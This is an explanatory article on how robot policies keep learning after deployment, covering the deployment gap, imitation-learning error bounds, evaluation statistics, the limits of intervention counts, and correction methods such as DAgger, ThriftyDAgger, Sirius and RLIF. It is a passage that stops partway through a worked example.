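# Improving robot policies after deployment: human corrections, reinforcement learning on the robot and fleet data

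## Why robot policies fail in the field and how they can keep learning

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. Developers usually train a policy under their own test conditions and then put it to work in a home, a shop or a factory, where it often does worse. This drop in performance is called the deployment gap. Developers can narrow it by continuing to train the policy after deployment, using corrections from people, the robot's own practice, or recordings from many robots.

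Robot policies can fail more often when conditions change. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, had a two-armed robot fold clothes using π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, with 20 attempts in each of four settings. It succeeded 15 times in the original setting, 13 times with new garments, 14 times against a new background and 11 times under changed lighting. With so few attempts, chance could explain even the largest drop, but other tests also found that changed conditions reduced performance. In the humanoid experiments of *HAF-VLA* (2026), an unfamiliar office chair near the robot's path halved π0.5's score on a laundry-loading task, from about 53% to 27%, and moving a target table by 30 centimetres lowered its score on a carrying task by 30 points. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe simulated tests in which the success rates of two well-known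 models fell from above 90% to zero when testers moved objects slightly from their training positions.

π0.5 belongs to the family of vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a large model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and developers then train it further to output robot actions. At each moment it receives camera images, an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and the positions of the robot's own joints. Most recent models answer with a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time.

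The further training is mostly imitation learning, in which people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the model learns to copy them. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict the person's action from each recorded observation. This gives it no direct guidance for observations that nobody recorded. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets, and cloth produces a great deal of it. David Held, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Knowable Magazine that the difficulty comes less from the fabric than from the number of ways it can crumple.

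More varied training data reduces the problem, perhaps dramatically. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports results for the folding model the company built for its home robot. Without broad pretraining, the model succeeded in 96% of attempts in settings like those in its final training data and in 14% elsewhere. With the full pretraining data, it succeeded in all 50 attempts in each kind of setting. In a larger test in unfamiliar homes, 778 of 785 attempts succeeded. The company was testing its own product on a single task and excluded socks and underwear, but it set its grading rules beforehand. At the larger test's failure rate, a household that folds 20 garments a day would still see a failure every five or six days. Sunday attributes the remaining failures to hard cases that appear only when the robot does the job repeatedly in real use. Better pretraining therefore leaves rarer failures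 for learning after deployment to fix, and these take longer to find.

### How small mistakes compound

Distribution shift can come from a new garment or a darker room, but a policy's own mistakes can also cause it in a familiar setting. Suppose the robot grips a sleeve two centimetres from where the demonstrators gripped it, and the fold comes out skewed. Skilled demonstrators rarely made skewed folds, so the recordings hold few examples of correcting one, and the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong than its last. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a later model, attributes to this process the fact that it is fairly easy to get a VLA to succeed some of the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The problem is called compounding error and is as old as learning from demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential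 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's work of 1988.

The standard mathematical treatment comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let a task consist of T decisions, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the policy's error rate, meaning the probability, averaged over the task, that it chooses a different action from the expert's. For plain imitation, ε refers to the situations that the expert visits, and the guarantee is

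J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

One factor of T arises because the policy makes about εT mistakes over T decisions. The other arises because a single mistake can affect nearly T later steps. Once the robot has left the expert's path, nothing in the training data constrains its actions, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step.

Now suppose that the training also covers the situations the policy itself gets into, and that ε is its error rate there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

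J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT.

The penalty for each mistake is now u instead of T. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' own algorithm, has an expert label the situations the learner reaches, and it comes within a constant of this.

With an error rate of one in a thousand (ε = 0.001) and 100 decisions, the bound on extra cost for plain imitation is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a tenth of the worst possible total. If repairing a mistake adds one unit of cost, the other bound is 0.1, up to that constant. Doubling the length of the task raises the bounds to 40 and 0.2.

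### What the bounds leave open

These numbers are upper bounds rather than forecasts. Plain imitation reaches the quadratic bound on some specially constructed problems, but a particular robot on a particular task may come nowhere near it. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 is also not quite fair, because ε stands for a different quantity in each formula. A policy may err once in a thousand decisions on the states in the demonstrations and far more often on the disordered states it creates itself. Nor is u always small, since a skewed fold takes a few seconds to undo but even an expert cannot recover from dropping a glass. Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T in the worst case, which removes the advantage over plain imitation.

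Both formulas have another limit that matters for deployment, which is that they compare the policy with an expert in the same environment, with the same starting conditions. They describe a robot that drifts off course in a familiar laundry room, but they don't predict how high ε will be in a new one.

Theorists also disagree about how much of the quadratic growth is unavoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attribute it partly to training the policy by counting mismatched actions, as the older analysis does. If developers instead use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more when it gives the expert's action a lower probability, the worst-case bound for a deterministic expert grows only linearly with T. Interactive methods such as DAgger achieve the same linear growth. The result assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly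 and uses the same learned parameters at every step.

Those assumptions fit robots badly. A robot's action is a list of real numbers, so a policy almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly, and an error rate that counts exact mismatches is close to 1 from the start. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the kind of accuracy on which Foster and colleagues rely is out of reach in this setting. They prove that for some systems the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than T². This can happen even in stable physical systems, where small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof for stable systems covers policies that respond smoothly and deterministically to the current state. It doesn't cover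 policies that commit to several actions at a time (a chunk), or diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Both strayed less in the paper's simulations, which is a plausible reason why chunks and diffusion models became common in robotics, beyond the usual explanation that they can represent several ways of doing a task. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

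The case for training on a policy's own experience therefore rests more on experiments than on the gap between T² and T. For example, in *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for updating VLAs as a group of robots works, corrections given while the current policy was running improved performance substantially more than additional data recorded in advance.

### Reward, value and advantage

Imitation also limits a policy to performing, at best, as well as the people it copies, who may be slow or inconsistent. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy instead learns by trial and error to increase a score. For example, in one task from *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a robot has 200 seconds to fold an orange T-shirt that starts flat on the table, and the fold counts only if the collar ends up facing upwards.

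The reward is the score the robot receives at each step. In this work, it is −1 for every step before the last. At the last step, it is 0 if a person judges the fold a success and a large penalty if not. The return is the sum of the rewards, so a quick success scores better than a slow one, and any success scores better than a failure.

A reward that mostly arrives at the end gives little information about what went wrong. If the robot turned the shirt the wrong way up early on and then folded it neatly, the attempt failed even though every later motion was fine. Finding the action responsible is called credit assignment, and the usual tool for it is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. For the shirt, the value is the negative of the predicted number of steps left before success, or a very low number if failure looks likely. After training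 on many attempts, the estimate should drop when the robot turns the shirt the wrong way up, well before a person marks the attempt as failed.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than what the policy would do on average in that situation. Amin and colleagues compute it over a short stretch of N steps:

advantage = (reward over the N steps + value afterwards) − value before.

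Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 60 steps from finishing a fold, which gives a value of −60. The robot makes a motion that takes 10 steps, and the estimate drops to 40 steps. The advantage is (−10 − 40) + 60 = +10, because the robot is now 10 steps closer to finishing than expected. If the sleeve had slipped and left the robot 75 steps away, the advantage would have been (−10 − 75) + 60 = −25. Training then makes actions like the first more likely, using one of several methods. All of them depend on the value function, which is also learned and can be wrong about an unfamiliar garment, just as the policy can.

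It also matters whose behaviour the data records. On-policy data comes from the policy that the developers are currently trying to improve. Off-policy data comes from any other source, such as human demonstrators, last month's version of the policy, or a person who takes control partway through a task. On-policy data shows the mistakes the current policy makes, but robots have to collect it again after every update, at real-world speed, whereas off-policy data has already been collected. Amin and colleagues train on both, and accept that their value function describes a mix of people and older policies rather than the current policy. They acknowledge that a more elaborate estimator could do better in principle, but chose this one because it was simple and reliable.

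### The deployment loop

*Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains a single policy on the experience of a whole fleet, treats deployment as a source of further improvement where developers used to see the end of training. Descriptions of the resulting cycle differ mainly in how finely they divide it. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) has "deploy, measure, learn, and repeat", while *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) puts a separate curation stage between the raw recordings and the training, so that only reliable labels get through. Six steps cover the ground:

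1. Measure how often the policy fails in the place where it works, and on what.
2. Collect recordings of its attempts there, including the moments when a person takes over.
3. Label them: which attempts succeeded, which actions helped, which recordings are unusable.
4. Train a candidate policy on the new data, usually together with the old.
5. Test the candidate against the current policy under conditions that the training data does not contain.
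6. Release it if it is better, often to a few robots first, and go back to measuring.

Parts of this loop already run in ordinary businesses. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by the robot maker Weave, whose machines fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat while remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. When the developers added Weave's data to the model's pretraining, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. The account doesn't give the number of loads. Qing and colleagues ran a smaller trial but reported their counts. They first retrained π0.5 on existing data and then ran two rounds of 20 practice attempts, with a person ready to intervene. The folding policy's successes out of 20 rose from 15 to 19 in the original setting and from 11 to 17 under changed lighting.

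Developers can easily underrate labelling and testing. A policy trained to copy all its own recorded attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so the usefulness of the new data depends on how well it is labelled. *Physical AI* (2026) says developers should keep a candidate policy only if it outperforms the current one on a set of evaluations never used in training. But each time developers use the same evaluations to decide which policy to keep, they slightly favour policies that happen to suit those evaluations. After enough rounds, a rising score may no longer mean a better robot. *Physical AI* therefore recommends refreshing the set from time to time and holding back a final set for reporting.

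Some optimists in the debate about AI risk expect feedback from deployment to correct AI systems' failures in unfamiliar conditions before those failures become dangerous. Robots offer a physical test of that expectation because developers can count the failures this feedback catches, time each correction and record what breaks in the meantime.

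## Measuring the deployment gap and whether an update narrows it

Developers measure the deployment gap by comparing a policy's success rate under their usual test conditions with its success rate where the robot is deployed. To tell whether an update narrowed the gap, they need both rates for the old policy and the new one. In Qing and colleagues' folding trial, the gap shrank from four folds in 20 to two, if changed lighting is treated as the deployment condition. But an update can also shrink the gap by making the robot worse under the usual test conditions, or leave the gap unchanged while improving both rates equally. Developers should therefore report both success rates as well as the difference.

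### Setting a baseline

Developers have to decide what counts as a success before testing. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of their team members watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. The researchers recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else apply them, which makes gaps in the description easier to notice. Some disagreement remains even then. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) had other reviewers recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the success verdicts. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters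 when measuring a ten-point improvement, but it is larger than the 1% failure rate of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time.

The starting conditions need the same care. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements and got similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who gave one policy the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have found a large difference between the policies. The team later reran one of the policies from the same arrangements after the lab was reorganised, and its successes fell from 13 out of 20 to 0 out of 8. If they had also updated the policy between the two tests, they would probably have attributed the drop to the update.

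Comparing this month's policy with last month's records is therefore risky. It is better to run both versions in one session, in random order, with an evaluator who doesn't know which is running. The TRI LBM Team set up one arrangement of objects, ran every policy from it once in random order, then moved to the next arrangement. The operator restored the scene each time by lining up the live camera image with a stored picture. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design and explains that lighting, wear on the robot and the operator's attention all drift during a session, and that alternating the policies spreads the drift about equally among them. A business that can't restore its scenes this way can still assign the two versions at random to different hours or robots.

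Developers also have to choose the test sites. *π0.5* (2025) used mock homes for its numerical comparisons, because they are easier to control, and three real homes for the most realistic test. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did not use fixed sites. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their identities. An evaluator at one of seven universities then arranges any scene, writes an instruction, runs both policies from matching starting conditions and records which did better. The team ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons, and the ranking came closer to the result of exhaustive testing than conventional testing at a single site did. This design suits a developer choosing between two versions of a policy, but a ranking doesn't show how often the better version fails, so the developer still needs to measure its failure rate.

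### Which numbers to record

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the criteria. Throughput is the number of tasks the robot completes per hour of operation. *Mulligan* (2026) distinguishes throughput from completion time, which leaves out failed attempts, so a policy can have a very short completion time and still spend half the day on failed attempts.

Interventions per hour is the number of times a person steps in, divided by the hours of operation. Its inverse is the mean time between interventions. Mean time between failures is calculated the same way but counts failures instead of interventions. The two times differ when a person steps in unnecessarily, or when a failure goes unnoticed, such as when the robot puts away a badly folded shirt. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) instead defines the intervention rate as the share of time during which an intervention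 is under way, so a single ten-minute takeover counts as much as thirty 20-second takeovers.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) had a simulated two-armed robot repeat each of three tasks for an hour at a time. The company then cut much of the slow movement through empty space from demonstrations and trained a faster version of the policy on them.

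| Averages over three tasks | Without the speed-up | With the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks per hour | 250.5 | 572.6 |
| Success rate | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Mean time between interventions | 72.4 seconds | 39.2 seconds |

An average of 72.4 seconds between interventions means about 50 interventions an hour, and 39.2 seconds means about 92. An attendant would have to help the faster robot nearly twice as often, although it needs fewer interventions per completed task (about 0.16 instead of 0.20). Whether the faster robot is an improvement depends on what the attendant's time costs and what the extra output is worth.

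The average time between interventions can't be calculated for a robot that needs no help, because that would mean dividing by zero. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) left out missions without interventions when it examined the distribution of times between interventions. Those were the robots' best missions, so leaving them out makes the robots look less reliable. It would be better to count a two-hour mission without help as an interval of at least two hours.

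### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the old policy succeeds in 18 attempts out of 20 and the updated one in all 20. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. The exact version excludes a rate if it would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit is the rate p at which

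p²⁰ = 0.025,

or 83.2%, the figure that *Physical AI* also gives. The new policy's interval therefore runs from about 83% to 100%, and the old policy's from about 68% to 99%.

These intervals overlap a great deal. The TRI LBM Team warn that a direct test can sometimes separate two policies even when their intervals overlap, but here it can't. If the policies were equally good and two of the 40 attempts failed, the chance that both failures belonged to the old policy would be (20/40) × (19/39), or about one in four. By the same reasoning, if Qing and colleagues' policy had not really improved, chance would still produce a rise at least as large as the one from 15 to 19 successes in the original setting about one time in 11, and at least as large as the one from 11 to 17 under changed lighting about one time in 24. The second result is encouraging, but a careful developer would want more attempts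 before relying on either.

A policy that completes a test without failing may still fail often in deployment. If it fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. A robot with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in 20, but at 1,000 attempts a day it would fail about ten times a day. The rule also applies to time, so 30 hours without an intervention is compatible with an average of one every ten hours.

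Larger tests narrow the range slowly. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that ten attempts leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and that 100 attempts reduce this to about 10. Comparing two policies takes more attempts. According to *Physical AI*, developers need about 356 independent attempts per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. By the same formula, showing that an update cut the failure rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 attempts per policy. Improvements therefore become harder to confirm as robots get better. Few laboratories could run a test that large, but a fleet making 1,000 attempts a day could test both policies in five days.

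Developers can save some of this effort by stopping early if they use a test designed for it. If they check the score after each attempt and stop when the new policy is ahead, they will often approve updates that changed nothing. A sequential test requires enough evidence at each check to keep the overall risk of a false alarm fixed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that needed up to 70% fewer attempts than standard fixed-size tests. The test also distinguished between policies sooner when evaluators scored partial progress instead of only success or failure. Partial scores also help with diagnosis. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies for flipping and serving a pancake completed the job in only 4 of 23 attempts but flipped the pancake in all 23, so the developers can tell that they need more data on lifting it.

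All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. Lifting the same mug 300 times under the same lamp shows very little about how a robot will handle other mugs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects tested. The same applies to homes. If outcomes within each home have a correlation of only 0.1, 300 attempts spread evenly over six homes provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

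### How large the measured gaps are

*SEVO* (Fang, Zhuang and Miao, 2026) tested the same policies in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, with 100 attempts per condition. A cheap robot arm on a wheeled base had to pick up a transparent water bottle and put it to one side. The policies were ACT, a small imitation-learning model that outputs chunks of actions, and SmolVLA, a compact VLA. The team also trained a modified version of each, using demonstrations with more varied backgrounds and lighting, a red lamp on the robot, and software that highlighted the bottle in yellow.

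| Policy | Training room | Unfamiliar rooms with similar floors | Laboratory with a white floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 30% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| ACT, modified | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| SmolVLA, modified | 83% | 75% | 5% |

Chance alone would not plausibly produce a fall from 75% to 30% in samples of this size. The exact size of the fall is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives the unmodified ACT policy an average of 63% across those two settings, whereas 75% and 30% average 52.5%. The modifications reduced the gap between the first two settings to 8 to 10 points, and the varied backgrounds contributed most of the benefit. They barely helped in the white-floored laboratory, since every demonstration had used a dark floor. After Fang and colleagues trained another policy on 80 new demonstrations recorded in that laboratory, the robot could grasp the bottle there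 too. This suggests that missing data caused the failure, although the team doesn't give a success rate for the new policy.

The TRI LBM Team used stricter controls, with blind testing and 50 real attempts per task, policy and condition. They compared performance in familiar conditions with performance on unfamiliar objects and at robot stations that had supplied no training data for the task. Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed. In simulation, the team also compared a broadly pretrained model, further trained on each task, with policies trained on that task alone. The pretrained model clearly did better on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 under unfamiliar lighting, textures and camera positions. Developers should therefore not judge an update only in familiar conditions, since such a test would have missed most of this model's advantage.

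*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of field tests, with 5,699 blind paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models without training them on the tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any task category. In a separate test, the VLAs were trained on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site. The best policies then averaged between 82% and 94% success on three types of robot, but none completed any task on a humanoid.

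Evaluators made up the tasks in the first test as they went, while the second test used a fixed list of tasks and differently trained versions of the models. The two results therefore don't compare the same policy in two places, and they don't show a deployment gap of 70 points or more that local data can close. The ranking in the first test poorly predicted the ranking after local training, so a business that plans to train a robot on its own premises should compare the candidates after that training.

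### What interventions hide

In most of these tests, the evaluators let the robot fail. In a working business, someone usually takes over before it can fail, so the recording doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a robot folds 1,000 shirts a week and tangles 40 of them. Left alone, it would recover from 30 of the tangles and fail on the other 10, so its success rate without help is 99%. A new supervisor steps in on all 40. Three months later, the supervisor has learned that the robot can recover from most tangles and steps in on only 12, including 9 of the 10 that need help. Interventions have fallen by 70% without any change to the policy, and one bad fold a week now gets through.

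The records still put bounds on the policy's success rate without help. The lower bound counts every takeover as a failure, and the upper bound counts every takeover as unnecessary. The range is 96% to 100% for the supervisor's first week and 98.7% to 99.9% for the later one. Both ranges include the true rate of 99%, so the drop in interventions is not evidence that the policy learned. Weave's reported fall in interventions per load at its laundromat is hard to interpret for the same reason, unless its remote staff followed the same rule for stepping in throughout. The fall in repeated missed grasps depends less on the staff's judgement, though stepping in sooner also cuts short a run of missed grasps.

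People differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let each person intervene once per run. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators. When the simulation was continued from each intervention, the robot did not explore significantly more ground with novices' help than alone, and in one of the four tunnels it did better without human help. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the study is weak evidence about experts, but it shows that a change of staff could alter an intervention count. Counting a robot's requests for help when it is uncertain has the same problem, since developers can reduce the number of requests by raising the uncertainty threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon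 Tasks* therefore recommends publishing the details of the detector alongside the intervention figures.

The same problem arose earlier with self-driving cars. California required companies testing them to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that treating the rate as a safety measure rewards companies for lowering it instead of improving the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since replaced these reports, partly because they included so many routine and precautionary takeovers. The new rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the department's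 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Developers can estimate the missing outcomes by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulated the few seconds after each takeover to see whether the car would have hit something without it. The results depend on how well the simulation predicts what other road users will do, and the company expected them to change as its models improved. For robots that handle cloth or crockery, it is often simpler to write down a rule for when to step in, hide from supervisors which version of the policy is running, and leave the robot alone on a random sample of attempts. Leaving the robot alone is acceptable when a failure means refolding a shirt but not when it could injure someone, so developers have the least direct evidence about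 how often the robot would cause the most serious failures.

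## Learning from human corrections during operation

A takeover hides what the robot would have done next, but it also records someone getting out of a situation the policy got into, which ordinary demonstrations rarely show. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found that fewer than 4% of the episodes included a retreat to an earlier position to try again.

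### From labelling to taking over

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard way to collect this missing data. It works as follows:

1. Record an expert doing the task and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
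5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After the last round of DAgger, the developers keep the policy that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which the track floats in space. A policy trained on the expert's ordinary laps kept falling off, however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and never included a recovery from the edge. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

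*DreamVLA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a modern model controlling a simulated humanoid, with an automated expert. After three rounds of DAgger, with a training set that had grown to 800 trajectories, the model succeeded in 54 of 100 attempts at one task. A model trained on 800 ordinary trajectories from the same expert never succeeded. On another task the scores were 18 and 0. On the remaining two tasks, DAgger led by 6 and 12 points, differences that could be due to chance.

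An automated expert can do step 3 for any situation, but people find it hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that in the simplest version of DAgger the expert's actions never reach the robot, so a driver labelling a car's behaviour turns a steering wheel that has no effect. People steer by watching how the car responds, so their labels get worse when it doesn't respond to them. Another version chooses at random, at each step, whether the expert or the policy has control. The driver experiences something like a delay in the steering and may overcorrect.

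HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person take over instead. They watch the policy drive, take full control when they think it has got into an unsafe situation, bring the car back to safety and then return control. Only the actions from these takeovers go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. A policy trained on demonstrations alone left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The test used only five obstacle layouts, so this is weak evidence. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster, while DAgger's policies became erratic in later rounds, when the human expert had less control.

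A drawback of this change is that HG-DAgger records how the driver steers back from the edge of the road, but not the turn that the policy should have made earlier. DAgger does collect the right action for the moment when the policy makes its mistake.

### Who decides when to hand over

With HG-DAgger, someone has to watch the robot constantly, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where that person can't recognise danger and react quickly. The alternative is for the robot to request help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have it do so when either of two estimates is too high:

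- Novelty. The developers train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the data and measure how much their proposed actions disagree.
- Risk. A value function estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current situation, giving less credit to success that is further away. The risk is one minus this estimate.

The second estimate is needed because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, every demonstration of threading a ring over a peg includes the moment when the ring meets the peg, but a small error at that point ruins the attempt.

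The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that the same share of the situations the robot has visited would exceed it. The standard for getting control back is stricter. The robot's proposed action must be close to the person's, and its risk must be below the median for the situations it has visited. This stops control from passing rapidly back and forth.

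On a simulated version of the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's final policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain imitation. Versions of ThriftyDAgger that used only novelty or only risk each succeeded in 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger, but each takeover lasted longer, so the person supplied about twice as many actions per successful episode (43.6 against 20.3). The extra data may explain part of the improvement. On a real robot that routed a cable, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

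The case for letting the robot ask for help is stronger when people have other things to do. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average when they requested help using ThriftyDAgger, and 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and choose when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, participants also played a memory game between requests.

However, a robot can ask for help only with trouble it detects. If all the copies of the policy choose the same wrong action, the novelty estimate stays low. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near the situations it was trained on, so in an unfamiliar place the robot depends mainly on novelty. The detector can therefore fail in the same conditions as the policy. Where a missed failure would be serious, someone should be able to step in without being asked.

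### Sirius: weighting the data by who was in control

HG-DAgger discards the data from everything the robot did by itself, although much of that behaviour was fine. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe Sirius, a system that keeps most of this data. They reason that the robot's behaviour is probably acceptable while a supervisor leaves it alone, except for the last few actions before the supervisor takes over, which probably weren't.

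Sirius sorts every recorded action into one of four classes and sets each class's share of the training. An action's weight is its class's share of the training divided by its class's share of the recordings. The recorded shares below are invented, but the training shares follow Liu and colleagues' rules.

| Class | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
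| Robot working alone | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Robot just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Interventions always get half of the training weight. Demonstrations keep their original share, because the robot's own data is poor in the early rounds. The 15 actions before each takeover get zero weight. They span about two seconds, which is how long the team's operator took to react to a mistake.

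The team started with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds. In each round, the robot worked under supervision while the next policy trained on the data collected so far. A round ended when the new intervention data reached a third the size of the original demonstrations. The supervisor made sure every task was completed, so the robot could do useful work throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and on a real robot that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. They compared it with three other methods. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) also gives interventions more weight, but it weights all other data equally, including the two seconds before a takeover. BC-RNN is behaviour cloning with a network that retains information from recent observations, and it gave equal weight to all of Sirius's data. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) uses reinforcement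 learning to learn a value function from existing recordings.

After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The share of human actions also fell more with Sirius than with IWR. The real-robot figure is less certain than the simulated one because it comes from a single training run per method and 32 trials per task, with only one operator supervising each task. IQL did badly, which the team attributes to the lack of failed attempts in the data. The supervisor had rescued every attempt, so the value function had little from which to learn what failure looks like.

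They also limited storage to 500 trajectories in simulation, deleting those with the fewest interventions first. This worked at least as well as keeping all the trajectories, over 3,000 in one task and over 1,600 in the other. Data from uneventful operation apparently did little to improve the policy.

### RLIF: treating the takeover as a penalty

Sirius and HG-DAgger both train the policy to copy what the person does after taking over, so if the operator makes clumsy corrections, the policy learns them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. It gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting so close.

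RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a human takes over and 0 to every other action. It then trains the policy with reinforcement learning to minimize takeovers. It needs no success detector or other reward.

Luo and colleagues prove upper limits on how far each method can end up from the best possible policy. Call this distance the shortfall. Then

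shortfall with DAgger ≤ operator's shortfall + error term,

shortfall with RLIF ≤ the smaller of the operator's shortfall and the judge's shortfall + error term.

The "judge" is a hypothetical policy that acts as well as the operator can evaluate. Someone who steers a robot arm badly but sees exactly when a grasp is going wrong has a large shortfall as an operator but a small one as a judge. The proof assumes that the person usually intervenes when the robot's action is clearly worse than their own would be, and usually doesn't otherwise.

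The simulated experiments fit this. On a two-legged walking task where a good reference policy scores 100, RLIF reached 103 when supervised by a simulated operator that scored about 20. The better of two versions of HG-DAgger reached 20 with the same operator. With an excellent operator, which scored about 110, RLIF reached 109 and HG-DAgger 113, so RLIF's large advantage in the first case came from the operator's poor control.

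RLIF's score with the poor operator also depended on the operator's good judgement about when to intervene. The simulated operator walked badly but used a separate, accurate value function to decide when to step in. When it intervened at random, the score fell to 19. An inexperienced supervisor who interrupts good behaviour would therefore be a problem, because RLIF would penalise the good actions. The reward also depends on what the operator notices. A robot that scratches the back of a cabinet, where nobody can see the damage, scores as well as one that leaves no scratch.

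With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. It also reached 95% success at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds. HIL-SERL, described in the next section, combines human corrections with a reward for completing the task.

### One episode under two methods

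Suppose a robot must put a plug into a socket and takes 7.5 actions a second, the rate implied by Liu and colleagues' figures. It picks up the plug and carries it to the socket, but at second 6 the plug tilts and jams. At second 8 a human supervisor takes over, pulls the plug back, straightens it and pushes it in. At second 13 the robot regains control, lets go of the plug and withdraws.

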